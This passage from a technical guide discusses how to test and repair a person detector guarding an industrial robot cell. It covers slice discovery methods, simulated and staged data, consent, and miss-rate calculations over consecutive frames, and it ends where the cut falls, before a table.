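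For testing, a simpler solution is to keep two separate sets and never merge them.

| | Natural test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| How the team chooses entries | At random from normal operation | To meet a minimum for every value and important pair |
| Measure of quality | Divergence from the expected shares | Coverage of pairs, with weights |
| What it estimates | The average miss rate in use | The miss rate in each condition |
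| Main weakness | Hardly any rare cases | Its overall average has no direct meaning |

The team must not add interesting cases to the natural set, because the set's value depends on random selection. It can add difficult cases to the balanced set at any time, provided it keeps them out of training. The training data can have whatever balance produces the best detector, since nobody uses them to estimate a miss rate.

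The balanced set can also give an estimate of the average miss rate if the team weights each condition by its expected share:

$$m=\sum_c p_c\,m_c$$

where $m_c$ is the miss rate measured in condition $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of entries in that condition. Take again the detector that misses 2% of upright people, half of those crouching in good light and everyone crouching in poor light. On a test set with equal numbers of all four conditions, it would miss 38.5% of people. Weighting the same results by the expected shares brings back the 5.4% calculated earlier for the cell.

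The weighted figure depends on accurate expected shares, and it assumes that people crouching in the test images resemble those who crouch in the cell on an ordinary day. If colleagues acted out the scenes, they may have crouched in the open, where all three cameras had a clear view. If the miss rate on the natural set is clearly higher than the weighted figure, either the expected shares are wrong or the cell contains some difficulty that the attributes do not describe.

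## Finding weaknesses that the description does not name

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors trained on street scenes missed pedestrians with aligned legs significantly more often than other pedestrians. The palletising cell's twelve attributes do not include leg position, so a coverage score based on them cannot reveal such a weakness. To find one, a team has to start from the detector's failures, or provoke new ones, and work out which condition caused them.

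### Grouping errors into slices

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property, such as "crouching people in poor light". Kurzidem and colleagues look for weak slices by inspecting the missed people frame by frame, one of several manual tasks that they hope AI will make easier. Automatic slice discovery leaves the sorting to software. Later studies often compare their methods with one that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. Applied to the palletising cell, it would work roughly like this:

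1. Cut every annotated person out of the test images and turn each cut-out into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Domino uses a network trained on images and text together, so it can also embed phrases in the same space.
2. Cluster the cut-outs by their embeddings and by whether the detector missed them, so that missed people who look alike end up together.
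3. Describe each cluster with a phrase whose embedding is close to it, such as "a person in a white hood".
4. Collect fresh images that match the phrase and measure the miss rate on them.

Domino itself only describes the weaknesses it finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They gave each case a known weakness, for example by making one kind of image rare in the training data. Domino identified the weak slice in only 36% of the cases, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

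### Checking the descriptions on other images

A method can also report weaknesses that do not exist. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images that contained an object such as a train or a giraffe, with the network's misses marked. The students described the kinds of images on which they thought the network failed. The researchers looked for more images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

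Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random groups of misses. These figures may be slightly too high, because the extra images came from the same collection that the tools had searched.

Slices whose images clearly belonged together were no more reliable than the rest. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools, because they look for errors, may pick out the failures from a group that the network generally handles well. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) presents slices of pedestrian images from a driving dataset and reports that its method consistently finds coherent slices, but coherence alone is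 weak evidence of a real weakness.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) used a stricter check that drew fresh images from a huge web collection. It compared Domino's automatic captions with descriptions written by people who could look at new images, see how the network performed on them and revise their wording. The table shows how often two image classifiers failed.

| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
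|---|---|---|
| Generic photographs of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Original validation images | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Matching Domino's captions, first version | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Matching Domino's captions, second version | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Matching descriptions refined by people | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's captions led to images that were about as easy as the original validation images, even though the comparison left out captions that made no sense or did not mention the object. Those made up 62% of the captions from the first version and 33% from the second. Domino did better in the student study, perhaps because people wrote the descriptions there and the network was weaker. In both studies, though, some convincing descriptions were wrong, and only further images showed which ones.

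### Methods that use vision-language models

Newer methods use vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with possible descriptions instead of clusters. A language model lists conditions that are likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others based on captions of objects in the dataset. A vision-language model then scores every object from 0 to 1 for how well it matches each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

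The method was tested on the errors four detectors made on about 12,000 public images, in which three researchers had identified 21 kinds of weakness. It proposed 102 slices, of which 74% matched a known weakness, and recovered 90% of the known weaknesses. HiBug2, an earlier method that combines descriptive tags, proposed 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched a known weakness, and recovered 71% of the known weaknesses. An engineer checking every proposal would have to reject about 27 slices from the new method and more than 2,300 from HiBug2.

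The test was easier than real use in some ways. The language model that helped to propose the slices also judged whether they were relevant. The researchers also replaced all errors outside the 21 categories with correct answers, so the test cannot show whether the method finds a weakness that experts have overlooked. Most of the method's success seems to come from the language model's general knowledge. Of the ten images that best matched each weakness, 62% were correct when the method used only conditions from general knowledge, 21% when it used only conditions from the captions, and 73% when it used both. General knowledge may help less in a plant with unusual clothing or machinery.

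*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) studies pedestrian detection. The method starts with a list of attributes, uses the vision-language model CLIP to label each pedestrian, and searches for high miss rates in the slices defined by every single attribute value and every pair of values. It cannot find an attribute that is missing from the list, but automatic labeling takes little effort, so a team could try many more attributes than its ODD contains. One detector missed about 6% of pedestrians in a large driving dataset, excluding small figures. In the weakest of its five top-ranked slices, which held 14% of the pedestrians, it missed 22%.

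Automatic labels are often wrong, which can hide a weakness or create a false one. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore check 60 images per attribute by hand and correct the miss rate. In simplified notation, the estimate is

$$m=\frac{r\,m_1-(1-q)\,m_0}{q+r-1}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the miss rates among people with and without the label, $q$ is the share of labelled people who really have the property, and $r$ is the share of unlabelled people who really lack it. Suppose the palletising detector misses 20% of people labelled "hooded" and 2% of the rest. If 60% of the "hooded" labels and 99% of the others are right, the true miss rate for hooded people is about 32%. (All figures for the cell are illustrative.) The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always so. A blurred figure, for instance, may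 be hard for both.

One false discovery came from a test on celebrity portraits, in which a network had to recognise that each picture showed a person. Without the correction, the top slice was "wearing a hat" with "pale skin". CLIP is poor at judging pale skin, and the corrected method discarded that slice as invalid. The network did have a real problem with hats, though. Measured with accurate labels, it failed on 69% of women in hats, compared with about 6% of all portraits. It often chose "artifact" instead of "person", which may partly reflect overlapping categories in its training data.

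Some slices reveal errors in the labels rather than in the detector. When experts used *VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool, to study 13 slices of a car detector's errors, one of the experts noticed cars that the detector had found but the annotators had not marked. A person should look at the images in each slice before anyone tries to fix the detector.

### A slice of people in hooded coveralls

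Suppose the palletising detector misses 2% of people in the test images overall, and slice discovery returns 50 images of people in hooded coveralls, 15 of them misses. The ODD lists both the coverall and the hood, and the dataset contains the pair, so a simple count of pairs would not flag it. The miss rate in the slice is 30%. A common 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

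$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.3$, $n=50$ and $z=1.96$, the confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Even the lower end is more than nine times the overall miss rate.

However, the interval is valid only if the 50 images are independent and the team chose the group without looking at the errors. If the images all show one cleaner on one afternoon, they are little better than a single observation. The second condition is not met, because the software searched for errors to find the group.

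When a team searches many groups for weaknesses, some will look bad by chance. If the detector missed exactly 2% of people under all conditions, and each of the cell's 1,056 pairs of attribute values had 50 independent images, about 19 pairs would still have four or more misses, an apparent miss rate of at least 8%. Chance would almost never produce 15 misses in 50 images, but grouping images by their errors can. For example, the test set might contain 300 images of people in hooded coveralls, of which the detector missed 21, or 7%. If the software puts 15 of those misses in a cluster with 35 similar images in which it detected the person, the cluster has a miss rate of 30%, and the team may wrongly apply that figure to everyone in a hooded coverall.

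The team therefore needs a fresh sample. It should first write down the description, such as "a person in a coverall with the hood up", and then record new entries that match it, with several people on several days. It should count every matching image, including those that look nothing like the original cluster. If 100 new entries, with one image from each, give 12 misses, the interval for the miss rate is about 7% to 20%. The weakness is real, but probably much smaller than the first figure suggested.

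Recording the same people with their hoods down would help show whether the hood is the cause. The misses might also occur mainly when people face away from the camera. The direction a person faces is not among the twelve attributes, so the team should add it to the ODD. The team can then decide what training data to add for this slice.

### Searching a simulator for failing scenes

In a simulator, a team can test its detector on scenes that its cameras have never recorded. The team describes each scene with numbers, such as the person's position, the angles of their joints and the brightness of the lamps. The software renders a batch of scenes, runs the detector and records its score for "person" in each. It then makes small changes to the lowest-scoring scenes and repeats the process. This usually finds failures faster than random sampling if similar scenes have similar scores.

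The search method can affect which failures a test finds. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared a purpose-built search with a simpler method on models that answer questions about the inside of a car. For several systems, the most frequent error under both methods was getting the direction of a baby seat wrong. After that, the purpose-built search most often found an error about a suitcase, while the simpler method mostly found the baby-seat error again, in the opposite direction. For GPT-5-Chat, however, both methods found the same two main errors.

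A failure in simulation may be caused by the simulation itself. The choice of rendered figures alone can change a detector's results, as Agarwal and colleagues found. The palletising team should restage each failing scene in front of its real cameras, with the arm switched off, before treating the failure as a weakness. It should also ignore the proportion of scenes that fail, because the search was designed to find failures.

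### Disagreement on unlabelled footage

A plant can record far more video than anyone can label, but reviewers can concentrate on the moments when two sensors or two models disagree about whether a person is present, because at least one of them is wrong. In the palletising cell, they could look at moments when only one of the three cameras detects a person. Kurzidem and colleagues also run a conventional motion detector, which needs no training data, as a fallback for people whom the learned detector misses. Saving every moment when something moves but the learned detector reports neither a person nor an AGV could also help the team find gaps in the data.

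At 20 entries an hour, a week of continuous operation has 3,360 entries. If the learned detector missed 2% of them, it would miss about 67. A motion detector that independently registered 95% of entries would reveal about 64 of these, and reviewers would not have to label the rest of the week's footage. Reviewers would still have to separate the missed entries from false alerts, such as a carton falling off the conveyor.

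The estimate of the remaining three is the weak point of the method because it assumes that the two detectors fail independently. Both could miss a worker lying still under a dark tarpaulin. Agreement between two learned models is even weaker evidence if their training data had the same gaps.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a system to align a detector's internal features with a general-purpose vision model's embedding of the same image, then measure the angle between the two. A large angle suggests that the detector may be missing someone. They designed the method to give warnings during operation, but a team could also use it to rank stored footage for review. They state that the angle also grows when an image is unlike the general-purpose model's training data. This helps with finding unfamiliar scenes, but a reviewer still has to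 check whether the detector missed anyone.

### Trials in which people try to go undetected

A team can also search for weaknesses with an adversarial trial, in which it locks the arm and invites people to try to cross the monitored area undetected. Cleaners, contractors and workers from other shifts are better participants than the developers, who may repeat the situations they already had in mind. Participants should use clothing and objects from the plant, and a screen should show them the detector's output so that they can build on whatever nearly works. The team records every attempt, including those in which the participant is detected.

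The difficult scenes that Kurzidem and colleagues staged for their test set come close to an evasion trial, but the team chose the scenes itself and did not ask anyone to evade the detector. Published results from real evasion trials with industrial detectors seem hard to find.

There is some indirect evidence that feedback helps. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, 40 people looked for failures in vision systems, once with suggestions that adapted to earlier results and once with a fixed search. They found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive tool. Twelve people found at least two weaknesses with it, but only one did with the fixed search. For example, those testing an object detector found that it missed bicycles and stop signs partly covered by snow. The participants worked with stored images, so the experiment supports giving people feedback but does not show how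 well a physical trial would work.

Some successful tricks will have little to do with ordinary work. If a volunteer escapes detection by crawling under a large carton, the failure is real, but the team has to judge whether a worker could ever look like that. Someone bending behind a stack of empty cartons might look similar. As with the simulated scenes, the share of successful attempts is not an estimate of the miss rate.

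### Weaknesses that nobody has recorded or imagined

Most of these methods can find a weakness only if someone has recorded it or can imagine it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery depends on the evaluation data. They had too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to determine whether these were a weak slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues say that incomplete attribute lists and gaps in the test data limit their approach. A simulator contains only the clothes and materials that somebody has modelled, and volunteers can try only the tricks they think of.

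Schmidt and colleagues raise a related objection, that lists of difficult driving scenarios require exact assumptions about an open world, and nobody can justify those assumptions. Comparing sensors on site footage partly avoids this problem because it can reveal a condition that nobody expected. But the condition has to occur in front of the cameras first, and if the arm is running at the time, the first person affected may already be in danger.

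## Filling the gaps with recorded, staged and synthetic data

The palletising detector missed 12 of 100 people in hooded coveralls, so the team needs more training images of them. It can wait to photograph such people when they come in, ask colleagues to put on coveralls, or generate images by computer. It can also start from a model that someone else trained on a much larger collection. The table roughly compares these options.

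| Method | Main cost | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording at the site | Waiting for rare cases, labelling | Highest | Performance in ordinary work |
| Staging scenes with actors | Actors' time, a stopped robot | Real images of acted behaviour | Performance in a chosen condition |
| Image augmentation | Almost none | Good for light and noise, poor for new clothes or poses | Tolerance of one simple change |
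| Simulation with randomised appearance | Building the virtual scene | Usually visibly artificial | Possible failures |
| Generative image editing | Computing, checking the results | Often convincing, sometimes wrong in detail | Possible failures |
| Large pretrained model | Little new training data | Depends on its original training images | Nothing without a test on real images |

### Recording at the site

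Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large, Complex, and Realistic Safety Clothing and Helmet Detection*, built the SFCHD dataset from surveillance footage of two chemical plants. For a week, they saved one frame in ten whenever people were present, then reduced the resulting set of about 40,000 images to 12,373, from about 40 scenes. Six safety inspectors labelled the images and three students checked the labels.

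Workers in the plants seldom break the clothing rules, so ordinary clothes made up only 1.54% of the labelled objects and bare heads 2.37%, even after the researchers had filtered the images to even out the categories. Because of the filtering, the proportions also no longer reflect how often each condition occurs in the plants.

The number of examples was a poor guide to which categories were difficult. The collection has 780 examples of ordinary clothing and 1,324 of clothing that shadow or glare makes hard to recognise. The best overall detector had an average precision of 0.56 on ordinary clothing and 0.30 on the obscured clothing, under the stricter measure that penalises loose boxes. Yu and colleagues attribute the low score partly to a shortage of examples, but ordinary clothing had fewer examples and scored much higher. If hooded people in the palletising cell are hard to detect because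 they stand in deep shadow, adding a lamp may help more than collecting a thousand more images.

Recordings from one site can also cover a very narrow range of conditions. Munasinghe, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2022), in *COVERED, CollabOratiVE Robot Environment Dataset for 3D Semantic segmentation*, labelled 218 lidar scans of a cell with two robot arms and an AGV, at one scan per second, for a total of less than four minutes. Two networks classified at least 96% of the points correctly on scans held back from the same recordings. The researchers conclude that their data represent the problem very well, but this test could not have revealed conditions missing from those few minutes. Their live trials with more people and a different robot are more relevant evidence. They report good results there too, although they judged them by eye.

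### Staging scenes with actors

Staging lets a team choose who appears and what they do. The most useful public example is from the railways, where driverless trains will have to detect people on the track. For *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera on a locomotive at a test centre near Görlitz, Germany, and filmed amateur actors. The dataset has 12,205 labelled frames from 61 video sequences, with 33,556 boxes around people.

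The actors appeared with and without the warning jackets that are compulsory there. They ranged from children to elderly people, and the scenes varied in clothing, posture, group size and medical conditions such as pregnancy and difficulty walking. One person lay on the tracks, and another wore a kangaroo costume. Ordinary recordings would probably miss many of these cases, and it would be irresponsible to wait for some of them to happen.

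To keep the actors safe, the train always moved away from them. The videos therefore do not show a person getting closer, so they cannot serve as training data for a system that analyses sequences from a train moving forwards. The palletising team would have a similar problem if it locked the arm during staging, because the images would never show a person beside a moving arm. The team could at least stop the arm in many different positions, so that the arm hides different parts of the body.

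Tagiew and colleagues recorded everything on one day, with no night scenes. They labelled every fifteenth frame of 25-frame-per-second video, so the labelled frames are 0.6 seconds apart and the collection covers about two hours. The 61 sequences are therefore a better measure of its variety than the 12,205 frames. The palletising team should stage its scenes over several days and change the lighting between them.

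People who are acting may also move differently from people at work. Someone told to crouch may do so neatly in the open, facing a camera. It would be better to ask them to clear a jam under the conveyor, so that the task produces the posture and the occlusion.

Software drew the first bounding boxes around people in RailGoerl24, and human annotators corrected them, which saved up to 60% of the manual labelling time. A team that does this should ask reviewers to search for people without a box, because the software is likely to miss people in the difficult conditions that the team staged the scenes to capture.

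### Privacy and consent

A worker may find it hard to refuse when an employer asks to film them. The palletising team should explain what it will record, who will have access and how long it will keep the images, and nobody should be penalised for declining. In the glovebox study, Sharma and colleagues gave participants an information and consent form, submitted the project for ethical review, and allowed them to withdraw their data later.

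Withdrawal of consent is only practical if the team can find every image of the person. Giving each person a code makes this possible, and is also necessary to keep anyone from appearing in both the training and test sets. The team should store the list linking codes to names separately from the images. After deleting someone's images, it has to check again that the dataset meets its minimum counts. The consent form should state what happens to models already trained on those images.

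Some privacy measures make a dataset less useful. Yu and colleagues removed information such as the time and the plant's location. A team that deleted these details could not split its training and test data by day or site, so replacing them with neutral codes would be better. Sharma and colleagues asked participants to hide recognisable features, for example with makeup. If those features included tattoos, the images would lack something the detector will encounter at work.

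If faces are blurred in training images, a detector can learn to find people by the blur, which is absent from live images. Tagiew and colleagues avoided this by getting the actors' agreement to publish their faces unaltered. A plant that keeps its images private may find it easier to restrict access to them than to alter the faces.

Another option is a sensor that records no faces. In *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data*, Basile, Sprute and colleagues (2026) use lidar for this reason. They describe the scans as anonymous and claim compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But if only one person works the night shift in a cell, colleagues could identify that person from the time of the scan alone.

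### Image augmentation and generative editing

Augmentation makes altered copies of images, for example by mirroring them, changing the colours or adding noise. It takes almost no effort, and most training programs do it automatically. But it cannot supply an appearance that the originals lack. Sharma and colleagues varied colour, blur, noise and rotation when they trained models on images of gloved hands, and the models still did much worse on bare hands.

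Generative editing can change how a hand looks in an existing photograph. Bhardwaj and colleagues used software to find the hand in each photograph taken at a dimension saw. An image generator then redrew only that region, following an instruction such as to add a tattoo or jewellery, and the new image kept the original bounding box. This gave them 6,507 edited training images, one for each real image.

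The researchers trained a detector on both sets and then briefly on the real images alone. Compared with training only on real images, this improved detection on the real test set and narrowed the gap for real gloves. They call the improvement "directional", so it suggests that the method helps but does not firmly establish by how much. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, since the combined training could run for up to 245 passes through the data, compared with 75 for training only on real images.

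Reusing the original bounding box is safe only if the hand hasn't moved in the edited image. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this with a program that locates hand joints. The joints moved by 22% of the hand's diagonal on average, whereas a shift under 5% would count as the same pose. Some of this shift is probably measurement error, because the program has trouble with decorated or gloved hands. For the palletising images, a person should check a sample to see whether the original bounding boxes still fit the edited workers.

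Automatic checks catch only some errors. *GlovEgo-HOI* (2026) digitally adds yellow work gloves to 15,948 frames of people doing industrial tasks. A program compared each edited image with its original and discarded the edit if the background had changed too much. The comparison left out the hands, so it could not catch a glove with six fingers. The resulting set is called "GlovEgo-HOI-Real", although the gloves are generated. A team should record the origin of every image, because a name like this could easily lead someone to count generated gloves as real ones.

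### Simulation with randomised appearance

Simulators are useful for training because they produce labels automatically. Randomising the colours, textures and lighting is meant to stop the model from depending on details that differ between the simulator and the real world. *ISC-Perception* (2025), which covers steel assembly, gives another reason to use simulation: taking real pictures on site is arduous and unsafe.

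In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) tested rendered images as training data for detecting warehouse pallets. Rendering 500 images took about two hours on a personal computer with one powerful graphics card, not counting the work of building the scenes. Models trained only on these images did far worse on ordinary pallets than a model trained on 160 real photographs, though the best of them did better than one trained on 16.

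Mixing real and rendered images helped most when there were only 16 real ones. Partly realistic rendered scenes helped most with ordinary pallets, while scenes with random textures, such as animal fur, helped most with pallets in unusual colours and positions. This suggests the palletising team should use random textures to prepare for unfamiliar clothing. The evidence is weak, though, because each real test set had only 20 images and some gains were no larger than the differences between training runs.

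Basile and colleagues found a much larger effect for people. They trained the same lidar detector on four sets of 2,100 scans and tested it on about 230 real scans of a factory entrance.

| Training scans | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All real | 0.10 |
| All simulated | 0.27 |
| Half real, half simulated | 0.54 |
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 0.45 |

The real training scans came from the grounds of a research institute. They showed one view with few crowded scenes, while the simulated scans showed three to ten people who often hid one another. The researchers think this variety explains much of the gain. They left out training scans from the factory to isolate the effect of simulation, so the experiment does not show how much simulation would add to good recordings from the factory. They also call the result of 0.54 insufficient for the intended use.

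Two studies of other industrial objects found smaller gains. In *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (2026), adding 150 generated images of scratches raised average precision by 4.5 percentage points to 83.3% on 129 real images, but the detector still found only 64.3% of the scratches at its chosen setting. *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025) reports that equal numbers of real and synthetic images worked best for detecting pressure gauges. Using three times as many synthetic images as real ones gave about the same result as using real images alone. Equal numbers also worked best for the lidar scans and the scratches, so that ratio is sensible to try first, although none of these studies establishes it as a general rule.

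### Starting from other datasets and pretrained models

A team can train a model on a large collection first (pretraining) and then adjust it with its own images (fine-tuning), instead of mixing the two. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the glovebox dataset, HAGS. They pretrained two networks on each of three other hand datasets and then fine-tuned them on different shares of the glovebox images. One of the three, HaDR, is entirely synthetic, with about 117,000 labelled images of hands around robot arms.

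Sharma and colleagues conclude that none of these datasets matched training on the glovebox images alone. HaDR was the largest and did poorly. But results varied considerably between runs, and one small dataset of real assembly work looked promising with the larger network. There was also some evidence of a modest benefit when fine-tuning used 70% of the glovebox images. The networks had only 5 and 30 million parameters, which kept them fast enough for live use, and bigger ones might have gained more from pretraining. They suggest that a smaller, better-chosen part of HaDR might have worked better than the whole.

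The glovebox and lidar results may differ partly because the glovebox networks already had real images of the task, while the lidar detector had none from the factory. The pallet study also found the greatest benefit where real images were scarcest. Together, the studies suggest that outside data help less as a team collects more relevant images of its own.

A general pretrained detector has been trained on images of a wider range of people than one plant could record. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, a report from a European rail project, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a COCO-pretrained detector on RailGoerl24 and another on OSDaR23, a collection of railway scenes from Hamburg. Fine-tuning greatly improved the scores on test scenes from the same collections. They later tested the original detector and both fine-tuned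 copies on new railway recordings, with these results for average precision under the stricter measure.

| Detector | People | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.345 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuned on OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuned on RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | Not tested |

The detector pretrained on COCO detected people about as well as the version fine-tuned on RailGoerl24 and better than the one fine-tuned on OSDaR23. It missed every train, even though COCO contains pictures of trains. The trains in the new recordings were mostly far away and in the dark. A large dataset can therefore include the right kind of object but not the conditions in which the detector has to find it.

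This detector's design dates from 2015, and newer models trained on far more images may do better, but there is still little direct evidence that they close a particular gap in detecting industrial workers. In one small, discouraging example, MobileSAM was the only one of the three glovebox models that started from published weights, and it was the weakest on gloved hands. However, its only prompt was a box around the whole image, which didn't show where the hands were.

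A pretrained model also complicates claims about coverage, because the team can count the hooded people in its own dataset but usually not those among the millions of images another organisation collected. The team can reasonably start from such a model if it leaves the pretraining images out of its coverage figures and tests the required conditions itself.

### Why synthetic test images are not enough

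In *Synthesizing Reality*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of construction workers entirely on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They wrote 3,000 descriptions, generated four images from each and labelled the workers by hand. The table shows the detector's average precision on synthetic and real test images.

| Test images | Ordinary measure | Stricter measure |
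|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.994 | 0.919 |
| Real | 0.937 | 0.642 |

The detector did impressively well on real images, given that it was trained without any real construction pictures. An earlier detector trained on real pictures reached 0.75 on the same images under the stricter measure. But a team with only the synthetic test would have thought its detector almost perfect. On real images, the detector had trouble with workers who were far away or largely hidden, and these are also the cases that matter in a robot cell.

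The synthetic test was easy partly because its images came from the same generator as the training set, and some may have come from the same descriptions. A generator's errors and omissions affect both sets. If it always shows hooded people facing the camera, the detector can get a perfect score even if it would miss them from behind. A failure on synthetic images gives the team something to check in the real cell, but success does not show that the gap is closed.

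Some synthetic tests deserve more trust than others. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) describes darkening real, unprocessed camera images and adding the noise that the sensor would produce at that light level. On most measures of detector performance, the results were indistinguishable from those on real dark images. The method changes one well-understood property of a real photograph, and its results could be checked against real images. The palletising team could use it to fill in light levels between those it has recorded. It would be less useful for emergency lighting, where the lamps are in other places and cast different shadows.

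### Checking a repair

Suppose the palletising team stages new scenes with hooded coveralls, adds some edited images and retrains the detector. It then needs a fresh real test set for this slice, with people and days that appear nowhere in the training or validation data. Running the old and new detectors on the same entries makes the comparison more sensitive, because both have to deal with the same people in the same positions. With 200 fresh entries, the result could look like this (all figures are illustrative):

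| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the person | 173 | 3 |
| Old detector misses the person | 19 | 5 |

The old detector missed 24 people, or 12%, and the new one missed 8, or 4%. The two detectors gave different results for 22 entries, and the new one did better in 19 of them. If the retraining had made no difference, either detector would be equally likely to do better in each of these entries. The chance of a split at least this uneven would be

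$$2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{22}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{22}\approx 0.0009$$

so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, provided that the entries are independent. The 95% interval for the new miss rate runs from about 2% to 8%, however. Hooded people may still be several times as likely to be missed as the average person.

The team also has to retest every other slice, because retraining can change the detector's response to any image. In the rail project, fine-tuning on OSDaR23 gave the detector a slight ability to find trains but made it worse at finding people. In the palletising cell, the team can use the balanced test set to look for such losses. A few of the 48 attribute values will probably seem worse by chance, so the team should retest those on new images before rejecting the repair. In a slice with only 50 entries, a rise from one miss to three could be chance or a serious loss,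 and the team would need more entries to know which.

A gain on one test set may not carry over to another. RailGoerl24 has only two sequences with a bicycle, and they look much alike except that the bicycle is standing in one and lying on the rails in the other. Neumaier and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly improved bicycle detection on test scenes from that collection. In the new recordings, the fine-tuned detector missed both of the labelled bicycles. The earlier gain therefore did not prove that fine-tuning had worked, though two bicycles are too few to prove that it had failed.

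Test images, including edited or augmented copies, must never go into training. This applies to the eight people whom the new detector missed, even though they are good examples of what it still gets wrong. If the team added them, the next score on those 200 entries would partly measure how well the detector had memorised them. Even if the team only studies the misses and stages similar scenes, the test set becomes validation data. The team should therefore record several separate test sets at the start and open a new one for each round of repair. With 200 entries in each, three rounds would need 600 entries by hooded people, on top of those for training.

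## Testing whether the miss rate is low enough

After the repair, the palletising detector still missed 8 of 200 hooded people, or 4%. To meet performance level b, the cell has to miss fewer than one entry in two million. Retraining alone is unlikely to reduce the miss rate on single images that far, so developers combine several images of the same person and then have to show that the combination's miss rate is low enough. Wagner (2017), in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation*, points out that such tests must show that the false negative rate is no higher than the safety argument assumes. This is likely to take many more tests than checking that a function works.

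### Nine frames in a row

Kurzidem and colleagues have published a worked attempt. On the 2,520 frames of their deliberately difficult test set, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, a miss rate $m$ of about 0.252. Their target is the limit for level b, $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, and they propose to reach it by combining the output of $n$ consecutive frames:

$$m^n<10^{-5}$$

The formula implies that the system misses a person only if it misses them in all $n$ frames. With eight frames the product is about 0.000016, and with nine it is about 0.000004, so nine frames appear to be enough.

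Because any single detection stops the arm, the rule also makes it stop for false detections. At ten frames per second, one false detection in 10,000 frames would cause between three and four needless stops an hour. (All figures for the palletising cell are illustrative.) The team could require two detections in nine frames instead, but the probability of missing someone would then be about 28 times as high. Even under the current rule, if the first detection came only in the ninth frame, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could have covered 1.4 metres before the arm began to brake.

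Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent, which they also describe as the absence of systematic errors. But the failures they found with unusual poses and occlusion are systematic, so their evidence contradicts this condition. They treat the calculation as one step in a repeated development cycle and plan to investigate remedies in the next phase.

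### A probability per entry and a rate per hour

Even with independent frames, the calculation compares $m^n$, the probability of missing one person on one occasion, with a target rate per hour. The team first has to multiply $m^n$ by the number of entries per hour. With 20 entries an hour, nine frames give about 0.00008 missed entries an hour, eight times the limit. Ten frames give 0.00002, which is still too high, and eleven give 0.000005, which is low enough.

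This assumes that the arm, once stopped, stays stopped until somebody confirms that the cell is empty. If it restarted after nine frames without a detection, every nine-frame stretch of a visit would be another chance to miss the worker. A 30-second visit contains about 33 such stretches, so the rate would rise to roughly 0.003 an hour.

The calculation uses a difficult test set, so its result is worse than it would be for an ordinary shift. If the detector missed 2% of people per frame, four independent frames would be enough. The assumption of independence is therefore a much more serious problem than the number of frames.

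### Misses that repeat from frame to frame

Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes, usually in the same posture. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object is correlated over time because it depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. One of its examples is a car that a lidar detector probably missed because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light, and neither condition changes between one scan and the next.

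*The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, explains that a hazard comes from a sequence of errors, but the detector works on single frames. A safety argument therefore needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence using the error probabilities of single frames, and this expression can differ between conditions. In a driving example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The simplest linking expression is the product $m^n$, which is valid only if the frames are independent.

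A slightly better one uses a model that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply to successive runs of a program. It has two parameters, the overall probability of a failure and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure follows another. Applied to frames, it gives the probability of $n$ misses in a row as

$$m\lambda^{n-1}$$

The team can estimate $\lambda$ from labelled video as the share of misses followed by another miss. The table shows the effect of $\lambda$ for $m=0.252$ and 20 entries an hour.

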